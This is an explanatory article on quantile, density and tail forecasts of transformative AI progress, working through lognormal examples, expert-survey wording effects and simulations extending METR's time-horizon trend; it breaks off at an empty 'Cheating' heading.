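# Tail-risk and quantile forecasts of transformative AI progress

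## What quantile, density and tail forecasts are

A probabilistic forecast spreads probability over the values an unknown quantity might take, whereas a point forecast gives a single value. The quantity can be next quarter's inflation, tomorrow's output from a solar park, or the date on which AI systems reach some level of ability. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research on combining forecasts, lists densities, distributions, quantiles and prediction intervals as forms of probabilistic forecast. All of them describe a probability distribution, and anyone who has the whole distribution in one form can compute the others.

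A tail forecast covers outcomes far from the middle of the distribution. For AI progress, most attention goes to the fast tail, where progress is much quicker than the median forecast, so a milestone arrives early or capabilities climb unusually high.

Much of this forecasting concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the economy and society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky proposed a threshold of this kind in 2016, according to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Later forecasters have often quantified it, for example as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

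Nobody can directly measure how far away such an event is, so forecasters use measures of present systems. One is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR, an evaluation organisation, times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve to an AI system's successes and failures on them, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses the stated rate. The result describes the difficulty of tasks the system can complete, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time a system can work alone.

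The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one scale of general capability. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the units so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

### The distribution of an arrival date

Let T be the number of years from today until some milestone. The cumulative distribution function, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), gives the probability that the milestone arrives within t years. It starts at zero and never falls. If a forecaster thinks the milestone may never come, F levels off below 1, and quantiles above that level do not exist.

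A threshold probability is the value of F at a chosen date, so the chance of arrival within two years is F(2). A quantile is the date by which arrival has a chosen probability p, according to the forecaster. The 10% quantile is the t at which F(t) = 0.10, and the median is the 50% quantile. *Generation and Evaluation of Space-Time Trajectories of Photovoltaic Power* (2016) defines quantiles the same way for solar forecasts, and adds that one quantile holds little information about the outcome, so forecasters issue a set of them.

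The density, f(t), is the slope of F. The area under its curve between two dates is the probability of arrival between them, but its height at a single date is not a probability. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) describes density forecasting as predicting the variable directly through this curve.

The fast tail is among the low quantiles in a forecast of arrival dates, but among the high quantiles in a forecast of how capable AI will be at the end of 2028. If the best available system never gets worse, the chance that capability level c arrives by date t equals the chance that capability at date t is at least c, so the two kinds of forecast must be consistent.

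### Two forecasters with the same median

Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, both give a median of 6 years until a milestone. Both use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Ann gives that logarithm a standard deviation, or spread, of 0.5, while Ben gives it 1.0.

| Probability of arrival by then | Ann (spread 0.5) | Ben (spread 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
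| 5% | 2.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 10% | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 25% | 4.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 50% | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 75% | 8.4 years | 11.8 years |
| 90% | 11.4 years | 21.6 years |
| 95% | 13.7 years | 31.1 years |

Each row is a statement such as "a 10% chance within 3.2 years". Two rows make a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Ann's 80% interval runs from her 10% quantile to her 90% quantile, or 3.2 to 11.4 years. Ben's runs from 1.7 to 21.6 years.

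A threshold probability is the percentage the table lists for a given date. Three years falls between Ann's 5% and 10% rows, and a straight line between them gives about 8.5%, compared with the exact figure of 8.3%. The formula F(t) = Φ(ln(t/6)/s) gives the probability for any date t, where s is the spread and Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The formula t = 6 × exp(s × z) converts a probability back to a date, where z is the bell curve's quantile for that probability (−1.28 for 10%).

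Suppose a planner needs two years to put a safeguard in place. The logarithm of 2/6 is −1.10. Dividing this by Ann's spread gives −2.20, and Φ(−2.20) is 1.4%. Dividing it by Ben's gives −1.10, and Φ(−1.10) is 13.6%. These are the chances that the safeguard comes too late, and Ben's is almost ten times Ann's even though both say "six years".

In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI, which he takes to include the ability to take over the world and at least a doubling of scientific progress. He also said that he could not rule it out within nine months. A reader who heard only the median would not know about that early possibility and would probably plan differently.

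"The most likely year" is an even worse summary. Ben's density peaks at 2.2 years because a lognormal curve rises early and then declines over decades, yet he gives only a 16% chance of arrival within those 2.2 years. His mean waiting time is 9.9 years. All of these figures fairly describe the same belief, and a headline could use any of them.

Ann's 1.4% chance within two years depends on the lognormal formula. Her table starts at 5%, at 2.6 years, so it shows only that the two-year chance is less than 5%. *A Composite Quantile Fourier Neural Network for Multi-Step Probabilistic Forecasting* (2017) calls a forecast parametric when the forecaster assumes a family of curves in this way, and nonparametric when the forecaster builds the distribution from a set of quantiles without assuming a shape. The choice of family makes little difference in the middle of the distribution but can make a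 large one in the tail. A log-logistic curve, which is similar to the lognormal but has heavier tails, can match Ann's 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles exactly. It gives a 2.7% chance within two years, about double her figure, and 0.29% within one year, about 17 times hers. Someone who asked Ann only for her median and quartiles could not tell which curve she had in mind.

### Three sources of uncertainty

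A forecaster who projects a trend toward a milestone can go wrong because the measurements are noisy, the trend's parameters are uncertain, or the trend is the wrong model. These errors differ considerably in size.

Measurement noise comes from the limited number of tasks, imperfect measurements of how long humans take to complete them, and choices in the analysis. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% time horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, and that results become more sensitive to such choices as fewer tasks are hard enough for systems to fail. A main author of the original time-horizon paper, writing for METR (2026), thinks that many readers overstate the precision of the figures. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting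 harder to measure.

On an exponential trend, though, an error in today's level moves the arrival date only a little. A 20% error moves it by about a third of a doubling time.

Uncertainty about parameters shifts the forecast date more than the 20% error above, which moves it by six to ten weeks. Sarma and colleagues cite a doubling time for the horizon of roughly seven months since 2019, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. A milestone twelve doublings away would arrive in seven years at the first rate and in four at the second. A confidence interval around the doubling time covers only uncertainty about that parameter. A prediction interval for the arrival date must be wider because it also includes the scatter of systems around the trend.

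Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the trend will speed up or slow down. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on systems released up to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing and because small differences in such early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is good evidence about past growth, but it cannot settle whether AI systems that help with AI research will speed up the trend or some bottleneck will slow it down.

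A good fit to the data also doesn't show that the trend measures the right thing. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes judgment, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Direct access to a developer does not always help either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence it relies on as open to several plausible interpretations.

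Doubt about the model matters most in the tail, for a reason that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out for catastrophic risks. A calculation gives the probability of an event X on the assumption that the argument behind it, A, is sound. The probability that a decision-maker wants is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an expert report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The same correction barely changes a moderate probability such as 10%.

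Ann's forecast shows a less extreme version of the effect. Suppose she keeps 90% confidence in her model and puts 10% on a faster one, in which AI speeds up AI research. The faster model has a median of 3 years and a spread of 1.0.

| Chance of arrival within | Ann's model | Faster model | 90/10 blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.02% | 13.6% | 1.4% |
| 2 years | 1.4% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| 6 years | 50% | 75.6% | 52.6% |

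Her median falls only slightly, from 6 years to 5.8, but her probability that the milestone arrives within two years more than triples, and her probability for one year rises about eightyfold. If the milestone did arrive within a year, the odds would be about 89 to 1 that her main model had been the wrong one.

Ord and colleagues accept that allowing for model error can, in general, lower a probability as well as raise it, but a very small probability has little room to fall. If Ann instead puts her 10% on a slower model that gives no chance of arrival within two years, her 1.4% drops only to 1.3%. The more serious weakness is that the 10% and the faster model's numbers are judgments. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values for such terms are highly unlikely to be available, but argue that crude values are still better than leaving the second term out.

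### A tail with no past cases

In most fields that use these methods, a forecaster can check the tail against history. Central banks publish density forecasts of growth and inflation. *Quantile Factor Models* (2019) builds such forecasts from the most recent 120 observations and tests them on outcomes from 1990 to 2019. Even that record contains few tail outcomes, since only about six of its 120 quarters should fall below a correct 5% quantile, and about one below a correct 1% quantile. A forecaster of daily share prices has some 2,500 trading days in a decade, and about 25 of them should fall beyond a correct 1% quantile. Weather forecasters get a new outcome every day and have decades of storm records.

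Transformative AI has never arrived, so forecasters have no set of past arrivals in which to count the early ones. Even extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events larger than those in the sample, requires a sample. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that no forecast of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly human-level ability across most economically valuable work) has ever resolved. Language models largely drafted their text, and the human authors checked it. They compare the field to early climate projection and pandemic planning, and doubt that a good record on short, well-specified questions carries over to forecasting when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

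Waiting will not quickly show whether Ann's or Ben's forecast is better. If the milestone arrives within two years, that will favor Ben's forecast over Ann's by a factor of almost ten. If it doesn't, that will favor Ann's by a factor of only 1.14, because Ben also considered that outcome much more likely than not.

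## Defining the event, the date and the conditions

Two forecasts can be compared only if they define the milestone the same way. Published AI forecasts often define it differently, and rewording a question can move the answer by decades. So before giving a number, a forecaster has to settle what counts as arrival, who decides whether it has happened, what the deadline is, and what conditions the forecast assumes.

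### The milestone and its judge

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that specifies most of these choices. The institute put it to a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (skilled generalist forecasters) in April and May 2026. The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The event occurs when more than half of the panellists agree that such a system exists.

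A footnote to the same post defines the milestone differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition requires higher performance than the 90th percentile but on a less demanding range of tasks than 90% of them in every occupation, so it isn't obvious which definition a system would meet first.

If the panel is the judge, the question will get an answer, but forecasters must then predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. Panelists may disagree widely. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists. They were using a looser definition of AGI, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

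A question about a panel's opinion also has to ask for a probability. In an earlier survey, the institute asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each of several scenarios as the closest match to the state of AI in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) correctly objects that the answers are not probabilities of the scenarios. Someone who expects 30% of panellists to pick the slow scenario should answer 30%, however likely they think slow progress is. The institute has since reworded its report of the result. The AGI question avoids the problem because it asks how likely majority agreement is.

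Other milestones have no practical test. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition describes the capability clearly, but no company is likely to face that choice, so observers would have to infer what the leading company would do.

Deadlines need the same care, particularly when a forecast covers only months. When the institute opened its survey on April 20, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A question asking whether a system would reach three hours by May 1 could resolve either way, depending on whether the deadline applied to the system's existence or to METR's publication of the measurement.

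### An 80% chance, and a median of 2050

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute also asked in what year this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

The year 2050 is a conditional median. It leaves out the futures in which the panel never reaches agreement this century. Suppose that a single forecaster held exactly the experts' views. Her unconditional chance of arrival by any date up to 2100 is

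P(arrival by t) = P(arrival before 2100) × P(arrival by t | arrival before 2100).

For 2050 this is 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%.

| Date | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Her unconditional median is the 62.5% quantile of her conditional forecast, since 50% divided by 80% is 62.5%. That is halfway between her conditional 50% and 75% quantiles, so linear interpolation gives 2057 or 2058. A headline of "AGI by 2050" would put her median seven or eight years too early.

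The correction changes the probabilities less in the fast tail, where a conditional 10% chance becomes an unconditional 8%. That difference would rarely change a plan. The correction matters a great deal in the slow tail, because her distribution has no 90% quantile before 2100.

The remaining 20% covers more than the chance that AGI never happens. It also includes arrival after 2100 and a system that meets the definition without convincing most of the panel. In the Cybernews poll, only 3.9% of researchers said AGI cannot be achieved. A forecaster who wants a "never" figure has to ask for it separately, and should say whether "never" means impossible, abandoned, or later than some date.

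### Why panel medians need not multiply

The 40% is right for one person who holds both views, but it may differ from the panel's median, because the expert with the median view on whether AGI arrives may not have the median view on when. An example with three imaginary panellists shows how large the difference can be.

| Panellist | Chance before 2100 | Median year, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Unconditional chance by 2050 |
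|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 50% | 2050 | 50% | 25% |
| Dan | 80% | 2070 | 20% | 16% |
| Eve | 95% | 2035 | 90% | 85.5% |
| Median of the column | 80% | 2050 | 50% | 25% |

This panel would publish the same medians as the real one, 80% and 2050, but its median chance of AGI by 2050 is 25%. No panelist's unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 can exceed their conditional one, so the panel's median chance can't be above 50%, but the two published medians are consistent with almost any value below that.

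Multiplying the experts' median answers would give an exact result if the experts all agreed, but they don't. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. This can be fixed by multiplying each expert's answers together first and then taking the median of the products.

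*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, instead averages the researchers' whole cumulative curves. Its 50% date is when the average probability reaches 50%. For Cara, Dan and Eve, the average chance by 2050 is 42%, so that date falls after 2050. A date from an average curve is a different quantity from the median of individual answers, even when both are reported as "the experts' median".

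### How wording moves the answer

The 2016 survey was the first in a series run by AI Impacts, a research project that polls researchers who have published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have stayed almost identical since then, so readers can compare answers across years and across different wordings within a year.

One question concerns high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another concerns full automation of labour, which is reached when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and the two dates should be close.

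The answers came out decades apart, in the opposite order. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The 2024 survey, published in September 2026, puts those dates at 2042 and 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio.

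| Survey year | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Ratio of the two waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 4.1 |

Both dates have moved much closer, but the wait is still about four times as long when the question asks about occupations. The ratio is roughly the same in the fast tail. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, four years away, and of full automation by 2037, 14 years away. A planner who cares about that 10% would see a much more urgent problem in the first answer than in the second.

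No one has fully explained the gap. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would account for some delay, but the survey asks when occupations are "automatable", which depends on what machines could do. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) acknowledged that leaving the occupation answers out of the headline date biases it. Until someone finds the cause, forecasters who use these surveys should quote both dates.

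Some changes of definition, by contrast, seem to make little difference. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes another survey, which asked researchers in 2019 about machines that can do "every or almost every" task that humans can do. The word "almost" should make the milestone easier to reach, yet the 50% date was 2060, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. The samples differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that respondents react more to the general picture a question brings to mind than to its exact terms.

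Forecast dates also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts uses two formats. With fixed probabilities, respondents name the year by which the chance of arrival reaches, say, 10%. With fixed years, they give the chance of arrival by a stated year. Both formats ask for points on the same cumulative curve, so the answers should agree, but Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the date by 10 to 15 years within a single definition.

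Each respondent supplies only three pairs of year and probability. Analysts then fit a continuous distribution to each response and combine the fitted curves, and both steps require judgment (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). As with Ann's quartiles, the chance of a very early date can depend heavily on the choice of curve.

The sample also limits what the newest dates can show. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it kept 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published.

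### Conditions

The AI Impacts dates are conditional on scientific activity continuing without major disruption. Other forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a forecaster also needs the probability that the condition holds and a forecast for the case in which it fails. The forecaster then weights each case by its probability, as Ord and colleagues do for the cases in which an argument is sound or flawed.

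A condition can also be evidence that hasn't come in yet. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey asking eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how they would respond to hypothetical results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives median probabilities of 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters that AI would make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts were already at 20%.

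Suppose again that one person holds both views, 8% overall and 18% given the research result. If she puts the chance of the result at 25%, her probability without it must be 4.7%, because 0.25 × 18% + 0.75 × 4.7% is 8%. If she puts it at 50%, her forecasts are inconsistent, because 0.5 × 18% is 9%, which already exceeds her overall 8%. The highest chance she can consistently give the result is 44%. This is a quick check on any pair of conditional and unconditional forecasts, and it often shows that the forecaster thinks the condition is much more likely than the overall forecast allows.

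Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts to be conditional on policy choices, because a decision-maker can learn little from an unconditional 20% about whether acting would change it. Conditional forecasts are useful but easy to misread. Governments may be most likely to restrict AI in futures where it is advancing alarmingly fast. The chance of transformative AI arriving early could then be higher given restrictions than without them, even if the restrictions delay it. Question writers should specify whether they are asking about futures in which restrictions happen or about the effect of imposing them.

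### Dates and levels are one forecast

The chance of reaching a level by some date equals the chance that the best result by then is at least that high, so forecasters can check their answers about levels against their answers about dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel both kinds of question about METR's 80% time horizon. The median expert expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and gave a 50% chance that it would reach eight hours by 2030. For a single forecaster, both answers are points on the curve of her median level at each date.

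Rising from the 1.5 hours on METR's chart at the start of the survey to 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 requires a doubling about every seven months, close to the trend since 2019. Rising from 3.4 hours to eight hours at the end of 2030 requires a doubling only every 39 months. The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours and then eight hours by 2028, imply a doubling every 20 months. Someone could hold both views by expecting a sharp slowdown or by doubting that METR will keep publishing the measure. These are also panel medians, so the person in the middle may have differed between questions. But a forecaster who finds such a change of pace in her own answers should be able to explain it or else revise one of them.

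### The choice of scale

A forecaster can express time horizons in hours or doublings, and waiting times in years or the logarithm of years. Quantiles can be converted directly between these scales. If there is a 10% chance that the wait is at most 3.2 years, there is a 10% chance that its logarithm is at most the logarithm of 3.2. The same is true for any transformation that preserves order. A transformation that reverses order, such as converting a doubling time to a growth rate, swaps the 10% and 90% quantiles.

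A mean depends on the scale used to calculate it. Ben's mean waiting time is 9.9 years, but if he averages the logarithms of the waiting times and converts back to years, he gets 6.0. The long waits in his slow tail raise the average in years much more than the average in logarithms. His most likely value also changes, from 2.2 years on the ordinary scale to 6.0 on the logarithmic one. If he gives any chance to the milestone never arriving, his mean waiting time is infinite, but his median is still a date as long as that chance is below 50%.

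The scale still matters when the forecaster fits a trend, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI output on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. A straight line through those two success rates passes 100% in mid-2029, which is impossible.

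The logit scale replaces a success rate p with ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success, which has no upper or lower limit. On this scale 60% is 0.41 and 70% is 0.85. A straight line through those points reaches 2.57 in mid-2030, which converts back to 93%. Mertens and colleagues project 88% to 97% by 2030 for most text-based tasks if recent trends persist. Error ranges also stay between 0% and 100% when converted back. With a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale, the 80% prediction interval around that 93% runs from 78% to 98%. It extends further below the estimate than above it, as it should this close to 100%.

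For thresholds near 100%, the forecast date can depend on the scale used to extrapolate. The straight line in percentage points reaches 99% success in 2029, while the one in logits takes until 2036. Two data points can't show which is right, though only the logit line stays below 100% after that.

The logit scale exaggerates small differences near 100%. Going from 98% to 99% is a bigger step in logits than going from 60% to 70%, even though it means only one more correct task on a 100-task benchmark. A score of exactly 100% has no finite logit. If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a perfect system will score about 95%, so the forecaster should set the ceiling there before converting the scores.

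## Projecting a measured trend with its error

Once a forecaster has defined the milestone, the most direct way to date it is to extend a measured trend. METR's time horizon suits this because it has grown roughly exponentially, so its logarithm lies close to a straight line. METR estimates a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If the milestone is a system with a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, it is log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings away. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the projected wait.

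The doubling time depends on which systems are included in the fit. METR (2026) published three values when it expanded its task suite to create Time Horizon 1.1, and Newsroom America gives a fourth.

| Doubling time | Basis | Wait for 3.8 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, systems since 2019 | 24.5 months |
| 131 days | METR, systems since 2023 | 16.3 months |
| Four months | Newsroom America | 15 months |
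| 89 days | METR, systems since 2024 | 11 months |

Each row is a point forecast. To get a distribution, the forecaster has to estimate how wrong each input could be and carry those errors through to the predicted date.

METR released a new version of its chart on November 20, 2026, with a report by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, the new version adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. The numbers in this section come from the older suite. Anyone making a new forecast should take the starting value and trend from the new chart, but can use the same procedure.

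### From task results to a horizon

Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR sets each task's length at the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, or uses an estimate where it has no usable times. An AI system attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. The curve that METR fits to these results is a logistic one:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

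where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Setting it to 80% gives a horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6, so its 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours. The same curve predicts 66% success on four-hour tasks and 98% on one-minute tasks.

The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that 20 near-identical tasks do not dominate the result.

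METR calculates the 95% interval with a bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population it came from. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task in the same way, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a horizon of 5.3 hours, with an interval from 2.8 to 12.2 hours.

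These intervals are wide compared with how far forecasters want to project. METR gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview. That range spans 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at four months per doubling. This uncertainty about where the system stood on the trend would remain even if the growth rate were known exactly.

### Simulating the wait

The simulation has five steps.

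1. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date.
2. Draw a doubling time from the distribution of values that the data support.
3. Draw a starting horizon from its own distribution.
4. Draw a deviation from the line for the system that reaches the milestone, because systems scatter around the trend.
5. Compute the wait, and repeat from step 2 several thousand times.

In each run, the wait is (3.8 − a − b) × D, where D is the doubling time, a is how many doublings the true starting horizon is above 12 hours, and b is how many doublings the later system is above the trend line. Sorting the waits from all runs gives the quantiles.

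Six systems in METR's January 2026 table each had a longer horizon than those listed before them: two versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A least-squares line through their release dates and log horizons gives a doubling time of 137 days. The standard deviation around the line is 0.66 doublings. Most of that scatter comes from the two GPT-4 versions, which have almost the same horizon although OpenAI released them eight months apart. METR's own fit since 2023, which uses more systems, gives a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161.

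The table below treats the doubling time as lognormal, using METR's estimate and interval. The projection starts from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, for which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 2.5 doublings above 12 hours and the lower bound is 1.3 below, so draws above 12 hours get about twice the spread of draws below. The later system's scatter is 0.66 doublings.

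| Errors included | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time only | 14.3 months | 16.3 months | 18.7 months |
| Doubling time and starting value | 9.3 months | 15.9 months | 20.7 months |
| Both, plus scatter | 8.4 months | 15.6 months | 22.0 months |

When the forecast includes all three errors instead of only uncertainty about the doubling time, the median hardly moves, but the 80% interval grows from about four months to almost fourteen. The fast tail changes most, with the chance of reaching 167 hours within a year rising from less than 0.2% to 25%.

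Starting from the latest record-holder tends to make the forecast too early, because a system often holds the record partly through luck or a favourable measurement. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the six-system line stood at 7.4 hours, well below the model's measured 12 hours. Starting from the line instead would move the median about three months later. Drawing the scatter only once makes the forecast too late, because developers release many systems and the first to cross 167 hours will probably lie above the line. A fuller simulation would generate each release separately and record the first to cross.

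The 0.66 also includes the measurement noise in past horizons, so it is appropriate for forecasting what METR will report but too wide for forecasting what systems will be able to do.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

In the table's first row, the forecaster uses the confidence interval for the slope as a prediction interval. That interval leaves out the uncertainty in the starting value and the scatter of systems around the line.

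Textbook regression formulas separate the error in the line itself from that scatter. Let s be the scatter around the line, n the number of systems, x̄ their average release date, and S the sum of their squared distances from that average date. At a future date x, the variance of the line's estimated height is

s² × (1/n + (x − x̄)²/S).

For a new system at that date, the variance is

s² × (1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S).

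The extra 1 accounts for the new system's own scatter around the trend. More data shrinks the other two terms toward zero but doesn't change the 1, so a prediction interval has some width however well the forecaster knows the trend. The last term grows with distance from the data, so both intervals widen as the forecast extends further ahead.

One year after the release of Opus 4.5, the six-system line reaches 33 hours. The 80% confidence interval for the line at that date is 17 to 64 hours. The 80% prediction interval for a new system is 12 to 86 hours.

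METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time also omits the error in the slope that comes from variation among AI systems. The bootstrap resamples task families, tasks and attempts, but uses the same systems in every repetition. An ordinary regression interval for the six-system slope runs from 106 to 192 days. It reflects the scatter of the systems but omits the error from the choice of tasks.

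### What the published intervals leave out

Every published interval assumes a particular period for fitting the trend. If the simulation uses the 89-day doubling time with the same proportional uncertainty, its median wait is 10.6 months and its 90% quantile is 14.9 months. With a 196-day doubling time, the median is 23.4 months, which is 8.5 months later than the 90% quantile of the faster forecast. A reader could not see this gap from an interval around either slope, and METR gives no interval for the 89-day estimate.

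A short period picks up a recent change sooner but includes fewer systems. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), said that growth may have sped up since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points drove the faster estimate. The data do not settle which period is right, so it is better to draw the period in each run as well. Giving each of METR's three periods a third of the runs widens the 80% interval to 7.4–27.5 months.

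The new task suite also steepened the slope, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two slopes measure slightly different quantities.

#### Modelling assumptions

The modelling mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 was a penalty on steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For strong systems, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the correction lowered recent horizons. Horizons for older systems changed less, so the correction also slows the trend a little. The doubling times of 131 and 89 days predate the correction.

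The 50% horizon estimated from a logistic curve also depends partly on failures in short tasks. When METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the system passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fit, and a flatter curve gives a longer horizon.

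Other reasonable choices also lower the estimate. Excluding METR's public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks that the model did unusually well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

Estimates of task length are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are probably those with the largest overestimates. METR's rough correction for this would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR considers the size of the effect very uncertain. These adjustments generally stay inside the published interval, but most of them lower the horizon. The simulation's early quantiles depend on the interval's long upper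 side, so they are probably somewhat too early.

Errors that affect all systems equally move the starting value but not the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons treating the times humans take on tasks as uncertain, using code that AI mostly wrote. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days each. The analysis could not test whether METR's harder tasks went to stronger human workers. That would affect the slope, because tasks would look shorter than they should by an amount that grows with difficulty.

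#### Cheating

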